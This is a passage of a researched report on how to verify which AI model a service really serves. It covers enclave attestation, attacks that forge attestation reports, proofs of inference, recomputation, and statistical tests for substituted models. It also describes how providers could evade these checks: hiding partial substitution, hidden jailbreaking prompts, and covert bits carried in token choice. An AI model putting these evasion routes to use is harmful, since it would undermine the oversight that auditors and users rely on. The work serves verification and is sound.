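| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 1.5% |
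| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 2.8–3.6% |

The low figures in the table depend on the workload and on changes to the serving software that weren't yet standard. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%. It fell to 1.1% with answers of 2,048 tokens, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt. Another single run with the same settings gave 4.8%, so only the repeated measurements, which gave about 3%, deserve much weight. *EnclaveX* (2026) similarly reports that the overhead on an H200 GPU is high for small batches and short inputs, and shrinks as they grow.

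A host that configures its software well could probably serve a large open model with the protection on using a few per cent more machines, while one that simply switches the protection on may need 50% more. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar hardware. They also found that the larger of their two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests with the protection on.

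### Obstacles for a frontier service

A large developer may serve one model on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips. Each type has its own keys, certificates and attestation report format, and some older machines can't produce a report. The software also differs between chip types, so each has its own correct measurement. With three chip types, two number formats and two software releases in use during a gradual update, a client would have to accept twelve measurements for a single model. Users could easily lose track of which of the twelve the safety tests covered.

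Frequent releases make this worse because every software change produces new measurements, and serving teams change their software all the time, for speed as much as for security. Holding back a security patch until an auditor has approved it would be dangerous. Gloria Z argues that once a firmware flaw has a fix, auditors should immediately treat machines still running the old version as insecure. Keeping the root of the weights separate from the measurement of the software helps a lot, because the root can stay the same when the software is patched. Modelwrap already does this, using one system image for many models.

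Someone also has to check which code each new measurement represents. The operator can publish every release in an append-only log, which makes it hard to build a special version for one user without leaving a trace. But a frontier developer's serving software contains trade secrets, so the public can't rebuild it. An independent auditor could inspect the code in private and sign the measurement, but then users would have to trust the auditor too. Gloria Z leaves open whether inspection works at all if the auditor sees only part of the code. She also expects tired engineers to take shortcuts, such as replacing a hash computation with an empty signature check.

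The hardest technical obstacle is that one answer can pass through many machines. Multi-GPU enclaves now work within a single server, but the largest services often read the prompt on one group of machines and write the answer on another. They copy large intermediate results between the two groups, normally straight from GPU memory to the network. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this direct route, so the data has to go through the main processor at each end, over a much slower encrypted path. They didn't measure how much this slows the service. A new industry standard, TDISP, could restore the direct route inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers they tested didn't support it.

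Attestation has to cover every machine on that path. A user's client can reasonably check one machine, which then has to check every other machine it uses and refuse any that don't match the expected measurements. The first machine's measurement must include the code that does this checking. Otherwise, the client gets a valid report from the first machine without knowing which model is answering.

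### Attacks on enclaves since 2025

Some attacks let an outsider read an enclave's contents, and others let the operator forge its reports. Forged reports threaten a safety claim more, because the operator could present the tested model's root while serving any other model.

Researchers have shown that both are possible with physical access. In autumn 2025, two attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM used a small device on the memory connection to defeat SGX, an older Intel enclave, and extract the keys that sign its reports. A third, TEE.fail, followed in October and worked on newer memory. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail is cheap, takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, "including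 in some cases secret attestation keys". They could then pass NVIDIA's checks while running AI workloads with no protection.

SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. On the two earlier attacks, Intel explained that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access, though an optional integrity mode adds some protection. In a separate case, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* classes a physical attack as outside the company's threat model but provides mitigations anyway.

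Enclaves are supposed to withstand software-only attacks, but in April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich published one that broke AMD's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious cloud host could interfere with how the processor sets up its protection at start-up, then read and alter protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time. The researchers had told AMD in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the fixes. In the eight months between that disclosure and publication, a report from a vulnerable machine looked valid to anyone who checked it.

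TDXRay, also from April 2026, is a side-channel attack, in which the host infers secrets from traces such as timing and cache use. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), says that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent it. Attacks like this could expose a user's prompt, which would be serious for a privacy service. They matter less for tying a result to a version, because learning secrets this way doesn't let the attacker change which model answers.

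Patches work fairly well against the software attacks, because an attestation report includes the firmware version and clients can reject machines without the fix. Gloria Z thinks the known flaws are numerous but fixable, and notes that complicated systems always have bugs. That seems too hopeful about physical attacks, which the chip makers have mostly declined to defend against. She points out that cameras and locked cages normally keep a rogue employee from making such attacks. These measures don't stop the company that owns the cages from doing so.

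### When the provider owns the machines

A provider that runs its own data centres has the physical access and control of the operating system that TEE.fail requires. If it extracts one signing key, it may be able to use that key to produce reports for other machines. A developer that also designs its own chips wouldn't need an attack, because it could certify any keys it wanted. Relying on attestation from such a company therefore still means trusting the company.

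A promise backed by attestation is still more useful than the current one. Today a developer can change the model by replacing a file, often with no bad intent, and nobody outside the company will know. With attestation, routine changes would show up automatically. To hide one, the company would have to extract keys or sign false certificates, and it would need staff willing to help and keep quiet. Hosting the model with an independent cloud company, on chips from a third company, raises the number of people who would have to take part. Gloria Z's long-term hope is for open chip designs that outsiders can inspect, such as OpenTitan. She finds the chip makers' control over the keys the hardest part to accept.

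She also points out that even if nobody breaks the hardware, an operator can run an attested enclave beside a second machine with a different model and no monitoring, which the enclave can't detect. This is a serious problem for an international treaty, where inspectors need to account for all the computing power in a data centre. It matters less for an individual user whose client checks the report, because that client won't connect to the second machine. But a provider could send users whose clients don't check to any machine, so a regulator who wants to know what the public is getting would have to require the check in every client, including the provider's own app.

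### Services in use

The companies that have deployed attested services did so mainly for privacy, to show that they can't read users' data. They didn't build these services to show whether the weights are the ones a safety document describes.

Gloria Z reports that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil had such designs in production by June 2026. Apple's service, Private Cloud Compute, handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In the pattern she describes, the user's device checks a report on the server's software before sending any data, and the company publishes logs or code so that outsiders can examine that software. All four therefore attest their software, but only Tinfoil's documentation shows that it also commits to the model's weights. It is unclear from Gloria Z's account whether the other three do.

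If Bicakci's summary is right, Microsoft Azure's confidential inferencing service runs a language model in an Intel enclave and publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model and system prompt, as well as the serving software. This covers much of what a safety claim needs. Its strength depends on whether the policy identifies the model by a hash of its weights or only by a version name, which the summary doesn't specify.

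Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in June 2025. Bicakci describes it as adding privacy for prompts and outputs to the Azure model, and Jin and colleagues cite it as work on keeping inputs and weights secret. Neither source reports that Anthropic serves Claude this way or that the design ties the weights to a published test.

| Service | Stage | Attests software | Attests weights |
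|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | In production | Yes | Yes, by Merkle root |
| Azure confidential inferencing | Offered as a service | Yes, and the system prompt | Model version; hash unconfirmed |
| Apple, WhatsApp, Google | In production | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Published design | Yes, in the design | Unconfirmed |

In spring 2026, Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to link a model's answer to a safety result at Anthropic, Google or Meta. A system card could mention attestation in general terms without providing an attestation. They did not examine Apple or Microsoft.

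Tinfoil has come closest to a complete chain of custody by packaging OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with Modelwrap, though OpenAI took no part in the attestation. A user can download the public revision, rebuild the image, and compare its root with the one in the report, and so connect an answer to the exact files that OpenAI released. To connect those files to OpenAI's safety results, the user needs OpenAI to add one line to the system card stating which revision it tested.

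## Proving which model ran without trusting the hardware

Anyone who relies on an attestation report has to trust the chip maker, and often the company that owns the machines. Two methods avoid this. The developer can supply a mathematical proof that an answer came from the weights it committed to, or somebody with a copy of the weights can recompute a random sample of answers on their own machines. Producing a proof takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer. Recomputing a sample takes little computing, but the developer has to share its weights.

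### From a model to a proof

*Sable*, a system for proving answers from open models, has public code and a full description, so it makes a good example. The procedure has five steps:

1. Turn the model into exact arithmetic. Models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies between machines. A proof needs an integer version in which every step has exactly one correct result. Each step becomes an equation, called a constraint. Dividing $z$ by 256 and rounding down, for example, becomes $z = 256q + r$ with $0 \le r < 256$, which only one pair $(q, r)$ satisfies. For functions such as exponentials, the constraint is that the input and output appear together in a fixed table.
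2. Commit to the integer weights by publishing a Merkle root, once per model.
3. Run the model on the prompt and work out every intermediate value. For 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, that means about 600 billion numbers.
4. Prove. The prover commits to the intermediate values, and only then gets random numbers, computed by hashing what it has committed to. These determine how it must combine the constraints into a much smaller set of equations. Because the commitment comes first, the prover can't adjust the values to suit the random numbers.
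5. Verify. The user's software checks the combined equations and compares values at randomly chosen positions with the commitments.

An old trick for matrix multiplication shows why random checks can replace a full recomputation. To check that $C = AB$ for matrices with $n$ rows and columns, pick a random vector $v$ and test whether

$$Cv = A(Bv)$$

Checking a claimed matrix product $C$ with a random vector takes about $n^2$ operations, while multiplying the two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes about $n^3$. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, a vector whose entries are drawn at random from $N$ possible values misses the error with probability at most $1/N$. *Sable* uses a more elaborate technique and puts the chance that a false proof passes at about $2^{-103}$, under an idealised model of its hash function.

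To save time, *Sable* does its arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ of about 2.1 billion, so $y$ and $y + p$ count as the same number. A dishonest prover could also cheat by finding an equation that holds modulo $p$ but is false for ordinary integers. *Sable* prevents this by adding bounds that keep both sides of each equation small enough that they are equal modulo $p$ only if they are equal as integers.

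### What the verifier learns

The verifier learns that the integer model with the committed weights produced this answer from this prompt. *Sable*'s proof also covers the random choice of words, which depends on a number the client supplies, and the rule for when the answer ends. The provider therefore can't cut an answer short or keep generating answers until it gets one it likes.

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights and intermediate values hidden. *Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might leak information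 about the weights.

The proof covers the whole input, including any system prompt, so a developer who keeps that prompt secret would have to commit to it too. As with attestation, the developer has to cover filters and routing rules separately and put the same commitment in the system card.

The same method can prove a benchmark score, as South and colleagues proposed in 2024 under the name "verifiable evaluations". The developer proves that the model produced each answer. If the questions and answers are public, readers can grade them; otherwise the proof must also cover the grading program. *Sable* takes 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token request, so a test with 1,000 such requests would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost about $64. That is affordable for a system card, but here too the developer should make the commitment before running the test.

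### How fast proofs have become

For language models, this work began in 2024 with two systems, ZKML and zkLLM. ZKML translated models into the circuits of a general-purpose proof system, while zkLLM used techniques designed for language models. *Sable* reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a 2,048-token run of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an A100 GPU, after spending 986 seconds on a one-time commitment. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds and a 183 kB proof that took 2.36 seconds to check.

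A more realistic estimate of the time zkLLM would need for a 2,000-token answer is something like a quarter of an hour. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats a much higher estimate of 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proving. That estimate multiplies both times by 2,000, as if they applied to each token, but the commitment happens once per model and a prover can process a finished answer in a single pass.

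Progress in 2025 was mostly on small models or slow hardware. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, generated proofs for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. According to *Sable*, this took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. The company Polyhedra (2025) claimed about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, but it measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 and estimated the time for a model the size of GPT-2.

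The systems that appeared in the second half of 2026 are far faster:

| | zkLLM | Attestable | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13B | Gemma 4, 31B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
| GPU | A100 | H100 | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Longest run reported | 2,048 tokens | 16K tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens per second | 2.6 | 53–77 | about 110 | 41–65 |
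| Proof size | 183 kB (7B model) | 4–8 MiB | 19 MB | 135–346 MiB |
| Time to check | 2.4 s (7B model) | 0.2–0.6 s | 17 s | 19–40 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Claimed | Yes | No |

These speeds come from different hardware and implementations, so they are only roughly comparable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed zkLLM's public release on one layer, and the result implied 25.5 minutes for 32 layers. That is 1.9 times the published time for the 13-billion-parameter model.

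FlashProve is fast partly because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token. Its rate of 110 tokens per second also counts the prompt's tokens. By default, a proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the one generated token that follows it. A batch of 24 such proofs takes 223 seconds, or about nine seconds each. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that this setting made no measurable difference to the speed. Even so, FlashProve is faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae.

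Anthropic's team, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, also used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol's security properties. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not match exactly. FlashProve includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which agreed with its fast verifier on every test proof.

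### Serving the integer model

A developer can't simply add these proofs to an existing service, because they apply to the integer version of the model. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. This is what one would expect from small differences over a long text. According to *Sable*, the most likely next token in FlashProve differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. If the differences were independent, a reply of 100 tokens would match completely with probability

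$$0.932^{100} \approx 0.1\%$$

even at the lower rate.

The developer therefore has to serve the integer model to everyone whose answers it may need to prove. *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5-32B scores 81.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. Ordinary 8-bit compression lowers the score by at most 0.2 points. Like any rounded copy, the integer version would also need its own safety tests.

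Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *FlashProve-Next* to remove this obstacle by proving answers from unmodified serving software, including hidden prompts and random sampling. The main full result is a proof that took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Part of the zero-knowledge argument is still open, so it is too early to rely on the claim.

### Attestable's launch and its technical post

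Attestable, a company with no connection to the *Attestable Audits* paper, announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026. It wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs were "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares the announcement with the company's more modest technical post. The method in the post limits the context to 16K tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can normally handle, and converts the matrix multiplications to integer arithmetic. The post describes its measurements, made on a single H100, as "alpha results".

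Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for one 16K sequence and 77 for a batch of four 4K sequences. These speeds are believable because *Sable*, whose code anyone can run, reaches 41 and 65 in the same two cases on a different GPU with a model of almost the same size. Attestable's small proofs and sub-second checks are harder to judge because the post doesn't name the proof system or give a security analysis, the prover's memory use or a total proving time. In November, Infobae reported that the company still hadn't published its code. Until it does, a regulator can't tell whether the proofs are sound, so they shouldn't count as evidence for a safety claim.

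### Why a rerun gives a different answer

Recomputation, which sounds simpler, means that an auditor with the weights runs the same prompt and compares the answers. The answers often differ even when everybody is honest. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same model and software ran one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

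Rounding can make the same model answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It computes $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ as 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times, but it computes $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ as 101. GPUs add up long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, other users' requests can even affect which experts process a token. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

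Special software can fix the order of the additions, so an auditor with the same hardware and software can demand an exact match. But large services use several types of GPU and change their software often, so Karvonen and colleagues expect auditors will still need to allow small differences.

### Setting the tolerance

Token-DiFR avoids diverging answers because the auditor doesn't generate a new answer. Instead, the auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into the model and checks which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the text so far. This is also faster than generating an answer, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel.

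Answers normally involve chance, so the auditor also needs the provider's random seed. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the serving software adds random noise $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

It then picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same noise, so any disagreement comes from the scores. If the auditor's choice is $\hat t$ and the provider's token is $t^*$, the divergence at that position is

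$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

Rounding could plausibly explain totals of 12.40 and 12.38, but not 12.40 and 9.10. The auditor caps very large values of $\delta$ and averages over many tokens. To set the threshold, they measure the same average on machines they know are running the model as claimed, covering every combination of hardware and software they will accept.

When the provider was honest, more than 98% of its tokens exactly matched the auditor's. The test distinguished a model rounded to four bits from the correct one almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and it also detected wrong seeds and simulated bugs. Anthropic has disclosed a real bug of this kind, which for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English prompts.

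The tolerance allows some deception. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted both A100 and H200 GPUs for one mixture-of-experts model, the test did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0. The more set-ups an auditor accepts, the larger the changes a provider can hide. A provider can also choose freely among nearly tied tokens. If 2% of positions offer two or three options, a 1,000-token answer can hide a message of roughly 20 to 30 bits. That is too little to disguise a different model but could matter if secret communication is a concern.

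Methods that compare the model's internal activity can work with far fewer tokens. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, detected four-bit rounding after two tokens. But these methods check only that the internal values fit the text. A provider could write the text with another model, run it through the correct one and submit the resulting values. An auditor who wants to know which model wrote an answer therefore has to check the choice of tokens too.

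### How many answers to check

If a fraction $f$ of all answers comes from another model and the auditor recognises such an answer with probability $q$, then $n$ random checks catch at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - fq)^n$$

For $f = 0.01$ and $q = 1$, 300 checks give a detection probability of $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$. This probability is the same whether the service produces a million answers or a billion.

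| Answers from another model | Recognised when checked | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Always | 299 |
| 1% | Half the time | 598 |
| 0.1% | Always | 2,995 |

Assuming perfect recognition is generous, because four-bit rounding took up to 300 tokens to detect and a refusal may be much shorter. Pooling many short answers doesn't help when only one in a hundred is suspect, because the other 99 dominate the average.

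False alarms also make substitution harder to detect. Suppose 1% of honest answers exceed the threshold. In 300 checks, the auditor should then expect about three alarms from an honest provider and about six from one that substitutes 1% of its answers, and a single sample of 300 can't reliably distinguish the two. The threshold has to be high enough that honest answers almost never exceed it, but raising it makes small deviations easier to hide.

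The provider also mustn't know in advance which answers the auditor will check, or be able to replace them afterwards. *VeriLLM* (2025) requires the provider to commit to the model's internal values before a verifiable random draw picks the positions to recompute. A zero-knowledge proof can settle disputes over a mismatch.

For a closed model, someone has to hold the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests small clusters of computers that both sides secure physically, so that rival states could recompute declared work without either stealing the model. The paper lists an important unsolved problem, how to detect code and data designed to pass partial recomputation.

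### Cost per answer

*Sable* estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer with its own serving software. Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times for FlashProve, rising to 94 at the heaviest load. Recomputation is about 200 times cheaper than a proof. On the GPU that *Sable* used, ordinary serving software can read 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds, which costs about 0.03 cents at the same hourly price.

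Sampling makes both affordable. A developer could commit to its answers as it gives them, then prove only those selected by a later random draw. At these rates, 300 proofs would cost about $19 and 300 recomputations about 10 cents. Checking a frontier model would cost more, but probably not enough to matter to its developer. Sampling doesn't reduce the larger burdens, though. The developer has to serve the integer model all the time to be able to prove any answer, and it has to let somebody else run its weights to allow recomputation.

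Recomputation is practical now for open models. An auditor can send requests at temperature zero, which makes the seed irrelevant, and check the answers against the public weights. Karvonen and colleagues did this for several companies that host the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For closed models, proofs are close to practical for short test questions but don't yet suit long conversations or agents. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, and *Sable* ran out of GPU memory when its developer tried 32K.

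No frontier developer is known to offer either method to its users. Anthropic has come closest with FlashProve, which fulfils its public commitment, quoted in *AViD Workshop 2026*, to develop a "prototype of provable inference". But Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's model, using four-bit weights from a third party, and Ticong reports that the code is an unmaintained research release with no announced link to Claude. *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that no laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy it.

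## Testing from outside whether the served model has changed

An auditor with no attestation, proof or access to the weights can still send requests and study the responses. Each response contains an answer and some metadata, and either may show that something has changed.

### The fingerprint in OpenAI's responses

OpenAI's older API returns a field called `system_fingerprint` with each answer. OpenAI says this field identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign of an underlying change. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field works as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent one prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests and collected 69,600 values. They kept the account, internet address, random seed and other settings the same, so the variation they saw had to come from OpenAI's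 side.

| Model name | Distinct values | Share of the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even the dated names don't lead to a consistent serving configuration. How much this matters depends on what the values stand for, which OpenAI doesn't document. A new value could reflect new weights, a software release or a different type of GPU. A varying serving set-up is a much more likely explanation than new weights each time, because if each value stood for different weights, OpenAI would have served 37 versions of a two-year-old snapshot within two months.

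They call a name unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, but they don't report whether the answers varied with the fingerprint. Their study therefore shows that the fingerprint field is a poor identifier, but not that the snapshots changed in any way a user would notice. A constant fingerprint wouldn't prove much either, since OpenAI could change the weights without changing it.

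The field did show which snapshot an alias pointed to. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which agrees with OpenAI's documentation. But OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can collect answers from the service and from a reference, then check whether one model could plausibly have produced both sets. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The reference can be an open model on the auditor's own machine or the same API at an earlier date. For a closed model, the earlier API is usually the only option, so the auditor has to collect the reference answers while the developer still serves the version it tested.

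The auditor collects $N$ pairs of prompts and answers from the reference, $D_P$, and $N$ from the service, $D_Q$. For two pairs $z$ and $z'$ with the same prompt, the similarity $k$ is the number of positions at which their answers have the same token:

$$k(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer in $z$, and $L$ is the maximum length. Pairs with different prompts get a similarity of zero. The test statistic, an estimate of the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is

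$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{z \ne z' \in D_P} k(z,z') + \sum_{z \ne z' \in D_Q} k(z,z')\right] - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{z \in D_P}\sum_{z' \in D_Q} k(z,z')$$

The auditor adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. Suppose the reference answers one prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". If each word is one token, the two answers within each set match at two positions. Answers from different sets match at an average of 0.5 positions. The statistic is therefore $2 + 2 - 2 \times 0.5 = 3$. Two large sets from the same model would give a value near zero.

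To judge whether a value is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the original sets come from different distributions.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real alteration, of 77.4%. The alterations were rounding the weights and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services run by nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost under a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every time, and on one task the output of its Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights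 about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI. The code is public.

A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why, and the cause can be trivial. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the MMD test rejected one Mistral service in every trial. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every other character by one place. After they restored the space, the test rejected the service in only 21% of trials.

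### One request per prompt

Because a provider can easily notice someone sending the same odd prompt ten times, the auditor in the test that Zhu and colleagues propose sends each prompt only once and takes the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers on a local copy of the model, scores all 101 answers by how unlikely their tokens are under the local copy, and records where the service's answer ranks. If the service is running the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks for 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they are from an even spread.

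Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that used an altered model for anything from none to all of their answers, and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and one that can't detect the alteration would score about 0.05, because it raises false alarms 5% of the time.

| Alteration | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
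| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

Both tests were good at detecting a jailbreaking prompt, which is text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. This is encouraging because such a prompt would invalidate a safety claim. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit rounding. The rank test also needs a local copy of the genuine model, so it works only for open models. Nobody has yet tried it against a provider that knows how it works.

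### Small changes and partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. They trained text classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copies, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself was also unreliable. It might name its family but could rarely give its size or precision, and a system prompt could usually make it call itself Llama.

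A provider can also hide a substitution by mixing the substitute's answers with the original model's. When the provider used an 8-bit copy for only 20% of its answers, the MMD test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

The papers disagree about how well the MMD test detects 8-bit rounding when a provider uses the rounded copy for every answer. Gao and colleagues found that it worked well, while Cai and colleagues measured a power below 20% for smaller models. The low scores in the table above are probably partly due to sample size, since Zhu and colleagues allowed each test only 100 answers of up to 30 tokens, compared with 250 of up to 50 tokens in the original work. An auditor should therefore measure a test's power on a known alteration before treating a pass as evidence that the model hasn't changed.

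Log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was, are a much stronger signal. Using them requires a reference copy of the model and a provider that returns them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 candidate tokens at each position, and Anthropic returned none. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a provider determined to hide a change.

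Newer tests have improved on this for open models. Honest providers run the same model in many legitimate ways, so the test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accepts a range of honest behaviour instead of one exact reference. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services tried, and it detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. The requests cost cents, and the scoring took a few minutes on a GPU. The results cover only two model families.

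Other recent methods also work on closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked three unofficial resellers against the official API. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" services gave answers distinguishable from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for such intermediaries.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the case closest to a published safety claim, in which an outsider compares an API's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour to detect changed weights. The paper acknowledges that new GPU software, a different GPU or a misrouted request can also alter the answers. A detected difference is therefore a reason to ask the developer what changed, but shouldn't by itself count as evidence of new weights.

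*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that its test covers only the sampled prompts and that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is faithful. This limit is serious for safety claims because many identity tests use ordinary text. If a developer loosened a filter for questions about nerve agents, the model would still continue Wikipedia articles exactly as before. The auditor has to repeat the safety test to find out whether its result still holds.

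### Repeating the safety test

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* illustrates what such a test has to control for with four small probes of live services:

- One looked at answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing. A tester who counts only refusals would misjudge these.
- Another compared different services offering DeepSeek V3 and found that their behaviour varied.
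- A third found variation between languages within a single service.
- The last sent repeated prompts over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness, and found changes over time.

The paper doesn't attribute any of this variation to a particular cause, because nothing public ties the services to a specific tested version.

The forum post *the name is not the model* reports a much larger gap. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same time through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, and had eleven other models grade the answers. The median grader judged that the model had complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. By a simpler automatic measure, the model complied with 51 requests only through OpenRouter, and 50 of those concerned things like fraud, hacking and piracy. The model refused nearly all of the 14 most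 dangerous requests through both routes, so a tester who used only such requests would have missed the gap.

On the same automatic measure, the compliance rate through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, although OpenRouter reported the same dated version throughout. The author also found that OpenRouter could send requests to two backends with very different compliance rates. A change in how it divided traffic between them might explain the fall. One person tested one model with 100 prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

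An auditor looking for smaller changes needs many more prompts. Suppose a model gave harmful answers to 2% of an auditor's prompts at launch, and the auditor wants to know if this has risen to 4%. With a two-sided test at the 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of prompts for each version is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.04 - 0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

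The auditor would expect about 23 harmful answers from the old version and 46 from the new one. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 prompts per version, while about 135 would be enough for a rise to 10%.

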